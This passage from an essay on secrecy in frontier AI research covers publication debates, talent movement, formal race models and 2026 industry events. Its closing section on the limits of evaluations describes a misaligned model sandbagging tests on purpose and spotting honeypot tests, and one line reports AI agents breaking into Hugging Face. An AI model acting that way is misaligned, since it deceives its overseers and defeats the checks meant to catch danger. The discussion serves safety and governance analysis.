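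The reasons companies give for secrecy can also change. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 post in which Anthropic said it rarely published capabilities work because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress. A year later, Albergotti reported that its stated reason was competition. Both reasons keep the same papers private today, but they lead to different decisions later. A company that fears competitors can publish a method once they all have it or it stops being profitable. A company worried about the overall pace of AI should also consider whether publishing would help smaller groups that haven't caught up.

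### Should safety researchers stop publishing?

Alignment researchers face the same choice about their own work. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, has called on them to stop publishing ideas and research about AI altogether, and to share them privately with people they trust. She thinks almost no research helps only alignment, because a small mistake can turn a design for an aligned system into a design for a capable unaligned one, and far more people are trying to build the latter. She proposes judging each idea by whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

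Leake rejects the excuse that an idea is already public. She argues that many people may have seen it without giving it much thought, and that mentioning it again, even as a warning, draws more attention to it. Her argument matches Conjecture's rule against revealing interest in published techniques. She admits that researchers have no good system for sharing such work privately, and suggests that those who can't find a safe way to share it should keep it to themselves.

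One reply was that safety researchers are too few to have much effect on capabilities. Suppose at least ten times as many people work on capabilities, and the two groups are equally talented. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, progress would speed up by at most about 10%, so their published safety work must speed it up by much less. But if they stopped publishing and this made them half as productive, safety research would slow by half.

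Suppose that published safety work speeds up capabilities by 2%. A capability that was ten years away would then arrive about ten weeks sooner. If secrecy halved the pace of safety research over the same ten years, five years' worth of work would be lost. The comparison favours publishing unless secrecy slows safety research very little or the published work speeds up capabilities by an unusually large amount.

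The effects of publishing a finding might sometimes be unusually large. Leake's defenders point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers helped to develop and which made it much easier to turn text predictors into useful products. One such case could outweigh hundreds of harmless papers, so the average is a poor guide to whether a particular result is safe to publish. Critics answer that companies working directly on usefulness would have found something similar, so the disagreement is again about how soon others would have made the discovery.

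Another reply was that laboratories already have more ideas than they can test and don't know which ones work. On this view, a speculative post does little harm, but publishing an experiment that shows a trick makes training cheaper could do a lot. Critics of Leake's proposal were therefore willing to consider withholding tested improvements, which are also what a private capabilities team produces.

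Obscurity also gives speculative work some protection, since most developers ignore papers without an impressive demonstration. But a pioneer who knows what kind of theory is missing will search for it and may recognise it without a demonstration. AI systems that read the whole literature could also weaken this protection. Researchers may find it hard to stop publishing in time, because the importance of a line of work often becomes clear only when most of it is public. Somebody else can then supply the last step, as nearly happened with plutonium in June 1940.

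The reply about numbers doesn't apply to a private capabilities team, because it depends on safety researchers being few and on their capabilities gains being accidental. A frontier team deliberately looks for the improvements its rivals most want and tests them on large models to learn which ones work. Each of its leaks could therefore be worth far more to a competitor than an average safety paper.

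## Hiring, departures and the cost of secrecy to the work

The researchers who find a private team's improvements can resign and take that knowledge with them. The team also has to persuade them to join and do work that few outsiders will ever see. Expert 3 complained that teams drop hints about their work and excuse this by saying they couldn't otherwise hire the best people. If that is true, a team will find it hard to stay strictly private and still reach the frontier.

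### What the right to publish is worth

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) tries to estimate how much salary scientists give up for the right to publish, using the job offers that postdoctoral biologists received before they accepted one. Comparing salaries between scientists would mislead, because the strongest candidates tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Suppose firms offer a strong biologist $100,000 with the right to publish and $120,000 without it, and offer a weaker one $70,000 with it and $85,000 without it. If the strong biologist takes the publishing job and the weaker one takes the secret job, publishing seems to go with higher pay.

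Stern avoided this by comparing offers made to the same person. Among each person's offers, those that gave more room for science paid less, even when he left out university jobs. Offers that allowed publishing paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. The result depends heavily on the same-person comparison, so it is weak evidence about people with only one offer. The data also come from one field and are more than twenty years old, and jobs that allow publishing may be attractive in other ways.

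If the upper figure held in AI, a firm that forbids publishing would have to pay researchers about a third more. For 50 researchers who would otherwise earn $1 million each, that is about $17 million a year, much less than the cost of training a frontier model. A well-funded team could afford this, but the extra pay needed varies a great deal from person to person.

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so without extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. *The Price of Silence*, based on Sauermann and Roach's earlier survey of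 1,400 junior life scientists, concludes that a firm can keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but its staff may be less able.

In the 2014 survey, people who wanted to contribute to society put a higher price on silence than people who wanted money. A safety-minded team that hires whoever accepts secrecy for the lowest price may therefore select against the motives it needs. This could reverse if recruits believed, as Expert 5 does, that secrecy was itself the contribution, but the surveys didn't cover that. They also recorded what people said they would accept before anyone had made them a real offer.

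### Apple's reversal

Apple used to forbid its AI researchers to publish. Fortune (2016) reported that the ban had hurt the company's hiring and made some people doubt that its research was any good. In December 2016 its new director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at the field's main conference that Apple would start publishing and talking more to academics, and its first AI paper appeared later that month. The aim was to attract and keep talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, said in the same article that "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact", so an employer that forbids people to discuss their work ruins their careers.

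That doubt is a separate problem from the loss of prestige. A researcher choosing between employers wants to know which has the best colleagues and ideas, and a secret laboratory can't easily show either.

Apple's decision to publish is good evidence that its managers thought secrecy was putting the company at a disadvantage when its competitors for staff all published. It is weaker evidence that publishing solved the problem, because Apple kept publishing and still lost Ruoming Pang, the head of its foundation-models team, to Meta in 2025.

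### Who joins the secretive laboratories now

By 2025 the main competitors had become secretive too, and secrecy no longer stopped a team from hiring strong people. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs. Since 2022, the number of staff in these jobs has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, which both keep the methods behind their best models secret, and by 27% at Google DeepMind.

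Anthropic also loses few people. In 2025 it hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Fast growth raises this ratio even if the same share of staff leaves, so a fair comparison needs a rough correction. If Anthropic grew at its average rate that year, every 100 employees became 252, so hires exceeded departures by 152. At 22 hires per departure, about 7 people left for every 100 employed at the start of the year. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21. Even after allowing for growth, Anthropic seems to keep its staff unusually well.

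DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder points out that DeepMind tightened its publication rules over this period. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* cites an anonymous remark to the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and reports that this was the direct reason some people left.

A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, and another 14% went to OpenAI. Someone who mainly wanted to publish capabilities research would be unlikely to choose either company. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, low morale, and stock in companies that had not yet gone public. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* reports that researchers were also frustrated by limited access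 to Google's own chips, which Google was selling to Anthropic. DeepMind had also merged with Google's other main AI laboratory in 2023 and turned towards products, so the publication rules were one change among several.

Control over what to work on may matter more to some researchers than the right to publish. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found a company with three colleagues. He said that outside a public company they might make decisions that weren't in the business's purest financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

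Enough strong researchers have therefore accepted money, stock and computing power in place of publication to staff a frontier laboratory. It is harder to tell whether a sense of mission has also replaced publication. Anthropic has lost few staff, as one would expect if they believed in its approach to safety, but people also stay when their shares are about to become much easier to sell. A small private team without a product would struggle to match any of these offers except mission, unless investors gave it billions of dollars as they did Safe Superintelligence Inc. Paying in stock also has a drawback for a team that promises restraint, because it gives every employee a financial reason to want a release.

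### What hiring tells rivals

A job advertisement has to be specific enough to attract the right people, but rivals can read it too. If a laboratory known for chatbots advertises for several specialists in training robots by simulation, its competitors learn that it is investing in robotics. A vague advertisement reveals less but attracts more unsuitable applicants. Many laboratories now call nearly everyone a "member of technical staff", which at least keeps a person's speciality out of their title. A team can also avoid advertising by recruiting entirely through friends, but it then risks hiring people who all think alike.

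Outsiders can learn about a lab's research from its staff changes, without any leak. Zeki compared the specialities of people who joined and left DeepMind over twelve months and found that 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners worked on large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound. DeepMind was gaining people in robotics and in machine learning for science. A rival with the same public profiles could repeat this analysis every month. A secret team of 20 could be easier to analyse than DeepMind, since one new hire would noticeably change its mix of specialities.

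The career moves of famous specialists are the clearest signal of a company's research direction. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Outsiders can guess without a leaked document that his company is betting on reinforcement learning, and the size of the round shows that investors found the bet convincing. Hiring and funding reveal a direction and how much someone is willing to spend on it, but not whether the method works. Knowing the direction still helps a rival decide which of many untested ideas to try first.

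Publishing also helps rivals recruit, because they can find people to approach in a paper's list of authors. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, named 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. A team that publishes nothing and keeps its staff off professional networking sites is harder to recruit from.

### What people take with them

Much of what a good researcher knows is *tacit knowledge*, or know-how that nobody has written down and that its owner may be unable to put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some laboratories failed even with such contact. In AI, an experienced engineer may sense early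 that a large training run is going wrong, or know which improvements in small models tend to disappear in large ones.

A non-disclosure agreement protects documents better than judgement. An employer can check whether somebody copied a file, and a court can order its return. It is much harder to stop former employees from using the judgement they developed on the job. Suppose a laboratory tested 20 approaches at $10 million each and found that one worked. A rival that tries them in random order will need 10.5 tests on average. If someone hired from that laboratory says "I'd start with this one", the rival saves about $95 million on average, and nobody may be able to prove that the advice came from a secret result.

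The legal cases of the past two years mostly concern files. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying confidential material before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired several of its staff to get its source code and its methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. The judge found that the complaint described what departing employees had allegedly done, but included too little to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged them or used anything they took. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, would be enough for a case, not on whether anyone stole a secret.

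In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that he had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account. Because copying leaves traces that lawyers can show to a jury, cases like Ding's provide little evidence of how much knowledge moves between laboratories when people change jobs honestly.

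California law makes such moves easy. Since the nineteenth century, the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from working for a competitor. Since 2024 it has treated these agreements as void even if the employee signed them outside California. Its courts also reject the argument that an employee should be kept from a new job because they would inevitably use what they know. An employer there can sue over particular secrets, but it can't make a researcher wait a year before joining a rival.

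Britain is less strict than California about non-competes, and DeepMind has used them to keep some leavers out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Other developers catch up quickly enough that most of the specific techniques a leaver knows will be outdated after a year, but their research judgement will lose less of its value. Critics also told TechRepublic that the clauses may push researchers abroad, and a strong candidate with several offers might avoid a laboratory that could shut them out of the field for a year. A private team that cared most about secrecy would still be better off outside California, although many of the people it wants to hire live there.

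Rapid growth makes these problems worse. If a laboratory's research staff grows by 152% in a year, at least 60% of the staff at the end of that year joined during it. Most of the people keeping the laboratory's secrets are then newcomers, and many still have friends at the rival they came from.

Sometimes a whole group leaves. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, and it now competes with OpenAI at the frontier. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked with Silver, and Misha Laskin left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI. People who leave together keep both their knowledge and their habits of working together, so they can start much faster than strangers could. If a private team splits over whether its work is safe, the people who leave could form a second private team, and Expert 3 thinks every extra team adds to the risk.

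### MIRI's closed programme

Secrecy can also affect the quality of the research. MIRI's researchers reported in 2018 that secrecy let them think more freely. Two years later, Soares said the programme it was meant to protect had "largely failed". He wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares did not know whether the cause was how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory.

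He didn't blame secrecy, and the failure is weak evidence against it. MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations for AI, and most attempts at something so ambitious fail whether or not anyone publishes.

The same 2020 update gives a reason to doubt the earlier report of freer thinking. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in quiet rural areas and again felt that their research went faster. MIRI noted that small retreats often produce unusually good conversations, probably because the retreats are new and short. The closed retreats of 2018 may have helped for the same reason, rather than because of secrecy.

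Accounts from people in and around MIRI disagree about what the secrecy was like. One former researcher objected to a rule that colleagues should not ask each other what they were working on, arguing that it hid little except who was on a secret project. The researcher thought staff could have protected the research just as well by saying that they had a secret project without saying which. Others replied that people with security clearances live with stricter rules, and that some researchers at MIRI may have found it simpler to say nothing than to keep track of what they could say. Another person had heard that the confidentiality norms left some people close to paralysed. Much of this is second-hand, and confidentiality limits what the people who know most about the secret work can say.

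The failure was also less useful to others than a public one would have been. If a group publishes an approach that doesn't work, other researchers can avoid it or find the mistake that made it fail. Soares still had some hope that somebody could rescue the programme by finding such a mistake, but very few people could look for one.

### Strain, isolation and blind spots

Conjecture expected its secrecy rules to be hard on staff. Most were young, many had moved to a new country, and they socialised mainly with colleagues, often by talking about their projects. Someone on a secret project could lose much of that social contact. Conjecture saw this as a security problem as well as a welfare problem, since a stressed or lonely person is more likely to reveal a secret. It thought the risk was greatest when a person's main project was secret, when the secret lasted a long time or was frightening,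 and when trusted friends were outside the group.

Conjecture's possible remedies included giving everyone some work they could talk about, and telling a trusted person roughly what a project was so that its members had someone to confide in. The second remedy increases the number of people who know about a project, which the rest of the policy is meant to keep small. Conjecture also wanted secrecy to bring neither social disadvantage nor prestige, so that a junior engineer might know something a senior one didn't. It promised none of the remedies, and its first preference was to avoid hiring people who found secrets hard to keep.

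Secrecy hinders the work even when everyone is happy, because a rule that keeps ideas inside small groups keeps other groups from using them. Conjecture's own policy says that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", and that such ideas are valuable only if people share them.

One reader worried that Conjecture's coordinator would have nobody to think with, and suggested that two people should know all the secrets. The reader also expected delays, because a busy coordinator who must approve each new collaborator can hold up a project without noticing. The team may learn only afterwards that talking to the right person earlier would have saved two months. The reader proposed deadlines: the same day for a question about sharing a private project, two days for adding somebody to a secret one, and five working days for an opinion on changing a project's secrecy level.

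The arrangement also makes it harder for staff to disagree with the leadership. Critics of Conjecture pointed out that employees who can't see most projects may not know whether their company is adding to the danger from AI. Experts 1 and 4 had seen or expected something similar in larger laboratories, where people come to share their employer's relaxed view of the risk. In a closed team, an employee who starts to adopt that view can't test it against the opinion of an informed friend elsewhere, as they could in an open field, because only colleagues know the facts. The colleagues who were most worried may already have left.

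## How rivals respond to what they learn or suspect

Even if nothing leaks and nobody leaves the team, a private team's rivals will guess how far it has got, and may take more risks to keep up. Secrecy could reduce this risk-taking by hiding the threat, or increase it by leaving rivals to imagine one. Two closely related formal models differ on which effect is more likely.

### Racing to the precipice

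*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

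A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so when *μ*, the maximum ability, is low, recklessness can make up for almost any lack of ability.

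Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. One example has two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

In the first case, *neither team knows any capability*, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/2. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains *sε*/2. But a disaster also becomes more likely in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.

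If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. A strong team expects to win even if it takes precautions, while a weak one takes fewer to improve its chances. The stronger team still wins, so disasters come mainly from races in which both teams are weak. The average risk of disaster is 1/3.

If *everyone knows every capability*, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.8. The weaker team can score 0.8 by abandoning all precautions, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without falling behind, and the risk is 60%. It would choose 0.6 if it knew only its own capability. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.2, the leader can be completely safe if it knows how far ahead it is, but would choose only 0.9 if it didn't. The average risk over all possible pairs is 5/12, or about 42%.

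Secrecy therefore reduces the risk from 42% to 33% in this example, but the result depends on the numbers. The same formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

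Public knowledge is safer in the second row, where the teams are less hostile and recklessness counts for more. In the third row, one extra team adds more risk than public knowledge does. A new private project adds a team, so it may do more harm by competing than it prevents by keeping its progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

Secrecy can't produce the safest condition, in which no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because it only keeps rivals from knowing. "Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that condition, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. Today's companies test their models constantly, so the realistic choice is between each company knowing only its own capability and every company knowing everyone's.

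### When the stronger team can lose

In the first model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two teams have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ after subtracting their safety levels, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably the higher-scoring team wins. A team that leads by 0.2 wins 50% of the time when *m* is 0, 73% when *m* is 5 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

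Public knowledge has two opposite effects. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners won't help the weaker team and the stronger one doesn't need to. Teams that learn they are closely matched cut corners to get ahead. When decisiveness is high, the second effect is larger, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. When decisiveness is lower, a small lead isn't worth much risk, so even closely matched teams stay fairly careful if they know each other's progress. Teams that don't know may still cut corners because they overestimate their rivals. In a simulation with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes more dangerous than public knowledge once *m* falls below about 6. At very low decisiveness, no team takes risks under either condition.

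When *m* is 5, a team that dropped all its precautions would still beat an equally capable, fully careful rival more than 99% of the time. Openness can therefore help even in races where extreme recklessness gives a large advantage, as long as small cuts in safety give only a modest one.

It is hard to say which side of the line AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. AI companies both scale up known methods and try new ones. Nobody has measured *m* for AI. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

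They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each team benefits less from its own care, so both take less care and the risk rises. This probably fits AI better, because a company that falls behind keeps building and running its systems.

### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War history. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had, hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the Americans built faster. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, when they themselves had 40.

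The United States built up its missile force in the early 1960s partly because it had wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. Rumours about a secret AI project could push a rival to speed up its own work in a similar way. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, going from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, which suggests that correcting a rival's fears may not stop a race that has already started.

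The space race has been used as an example of how close competitors respond to public knowledge of a rival's progress. Before Sputnik, American officials knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower gave the American one low priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he made it urgent. An American launch attempt failed that December, and the first American satellite reached orbit about four months after Sputnik.

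South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is the best example in favour of secrecy. The country assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, without setting off a regional race. The United States suspected the programme and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, a milder response than an announced bomb might have provoked. But South Africa's neighbours had little ability to build nuclear weapons, so they might not have raced even if they had known. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have rivals who can respond within months.

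### Leaks, bluffs and broken agreements

In both models, secrecy affects only who knows how capable each team is. A real leak can also make a rival more capable. In the earlier example with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, if stolen work raises the weaker team to 1.0 and both sides know it, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 60% to 80%, even though the weaker team still loses.

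Spying can also let one team see its rival's progress without the rival knowing. Neither model covers this case, or a team that bluffs, as the Soviet Union did. Both models also assume there is only one prize. AI companies compete for customers with every new release, so a company that loses one round can earn money from the next, and may have less reason to risk everything on a single win.

The models also give each team only one decision, so no team can watch a rival and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or "pace", keeping capabilities level with safety knowledge.

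Fear of starting a race can keep firms from advancing capabilities faster than safety, but only if each would notice soon enough when the other sped up. A firm that can hide its internal progress for a time *L* can race undetected and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If *g* is one half, six months of concealment gives a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead.

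How much secrecy matters depends on the danger. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, *g* is 1/2, and disaster strikes at a constant rate once capabilities are ahead of safety. If that rate is below 0.5, the firms won't keep pacing even if they can see each other's progress almost immediately. If it is 1 or more, they can keep pacing no matter how long progress stays hidden. Between those values, they can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation that tracks a firm's progress from inside.

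In the model, firms agree on how fast safety knowledge is advancing and whether capabilities have overtaken it. Real companies disagree about both, so one might think it was pacing while its rival thought it was racing. Still, the model shows a downside of secrecy that the one-decision models can't. The causation may also run the other way, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder.

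### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simplified race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

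The researchers predicted, before collecting data, that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were about as reckless as those facing 60%.

Later exploratory analysis found that players responded to each other. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, seeing the opponent play unsafe raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 80%. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was barely statistically significant in the fullest analysis and not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices.

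Players in the experiment could respond to each other's previous moves, so it doesn't test secrecy. But it suggests that visible recklessness spreads. A private team can avoid setting that example, though it also gives up the chance to set a visible example of caution.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but mostly kept from the public, partly because false answers could damage its reputation. ChatGPT's success changed Google's priorities. The New York Times reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January the paper described an internal presentation with proposals to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept and to speed up its ethics reviews.

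Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg later reported that some employees had urged the company not to launch it.

Google's response to ChatGPT is good evidence that a rival's product can make a company less cautious. Google had invented the transformer and already knew how to build a chatbot. It responded because millions of people were using ChatGPT and might stop using Google's search engine. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, Google would have had much less reason to hurry. However, the risks Google accepted were mainly false or offensive answers, and a company might behave differently if it thought a release could cause a catastrophe.

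### Restraint and rivalry in 2026

In 2026 AI companies announced systems they weren't releasing, and their employees increasingly asked for a way to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement that Jack Clark described, appeared in July with 1,386 signatures and called for an international effort to create the ability to slow down. A company can support that effort without slowing down itself.

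Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a week in early September when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Between the two announcements, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly.

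A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators whatever others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

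OpenAI's mathematical announcement shouldn't get the credit for this agreement, because employees had asked for help slowing down two months before it and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. The companies' pauses that summer also followed trouble with their own systems, not news of a rival's progress. But the leaders of rival companies still endorsed restraint within days of the announcement, which is some evidence that news of a strong secret model doesn't always make rivals call for more speed.

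Their actions were more mixed. Anthropic published a system card for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the same month as the essay. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were level on one index of capabilities, and a research version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. The two companies seemed to be competing even over systems they hadn't released. The dates don't show whether OpenAI's announcement spurred Anthropic on, since Anthropic may have been working on mathematics long before it.

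A company that thinks it is behind can sincerely support pacing and still release new systems. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and only the leader slows down. The clearest test of sincerity would be whether a company slowed down when it knew it was ahead, but outsiders can't tell whose unreleased systems are ahead.

Both companies have also made some of their progress more visible, Anthropic through METR's October assessment and OpenAI through its perplexity figures. Neither step slows development by itself, but each gives rivals better information about whether another company is racing.

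Mandatory checks have met more resistance. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards the government had yet to require, including a policy on reporting serious incidents. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who worry that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established companies.

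The Trump administration saw a slowdown as a threat. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, arguing that China wouldn't. An agreement among American companies would not cover China, the rival the US government fears most.

### Suspicion without measurement

Rivals of a secretive team will often suspect that it has made progress but not know how much. They may infer progress from hiring, new investors or an unusual silence. They will then act on their guess, whether or not it is right.

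Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for winning, a rival's best safety level can depend heavily on its guess about a secretive team's score. One example is a rival with a capability of 1.5, in a race with decisiveness of 6, that regards the team's success as no better than a disaster. If it thinks the team's score is 0, its best choice is full safety. If a rumour raises its guess to 0.8, its best safety level falls to about 0.56. If it guesses 2, the best level is about 0.17, even though it would then have only about a 2% chance of winning. Such a rival keeps competing when it thinks it is far behind because, in its view, a disaster would be no worse than losing.

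A less hostile rival has more reason to be careful, but only if it trusts the team to be careful too. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the rival still guesses a score of 2. Its best safety level is about 0.67 if it believes the secretive team is taking full precautions, but only about 0.27 if it believes the team's safety level is 0.2. Secrecy hides a team's precautions as well as its progress, so rivals may assume that even a careful team is taking few precautions.

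These numbers measure how much safety a rival gives up, which can change even if its speed doesn't. Even if Kokotajlo is right that rivals already go about as fast as they can, they may shorten their tests or release a system earlier in response to a rumour.

A secretive team should expect the strongest reaction from hostile rivals who overestimate it, and little reaction from those who haven't noticed it or don't believe rumours of its progress. It can't easily calm the hostile rivals by denying progress, because a team with a real lead would do the same. A credible demonstration that it was only slightly ahead, or behind, could reassure distant rivals but might make close ones more reckless if winning the race would be decisive. The demonstration could also disappoint investors and recruits who were attracted by the rumours.

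## Whether a team can tell that its system is unsafe

A team's precautions matter only if it can recognise when it has built an unsafe system. Expert 3 makes this ability a condition of acceptable private research, and considers it much harder than trying to build a safe system. A sincere promise to hold back anything dangerous doesn't help if an unsafe system passes the team's own tests.

### What testing can prove

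If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the testers know it can do so, but they learn much less if it fails, because better instructions, better tools or a little extra training might have let it succeed. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a MIRI paper, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper bound.

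In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A company that had relied on the first result would have chosen safeguards suited to a much weaker system.

Failing to detect a dangerous ability matters less if the only worry is misuse. Testers then just need to be better than attackers at drawing out such abilities, and they can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. Outsiders also can't misuse a system that a team keeps private, unless someone steals it.

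A misaligned system acting on its own is harder to test, because it may be better at using its abilities than the testers are at finding them. It might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". Testers can sometimes bring out a hidden ability by training the model on correct answers. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can't do this for an ability that no human has, because they don't have the correct answers.

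Testing a system's goals is harder still. In a "honeypot" test, the model gets a chance to do harm when it seems that nobody is watching. If it takes the chance, the testers have found a fault, but if it doesn't, it may be well-behaved or may have detected the test.

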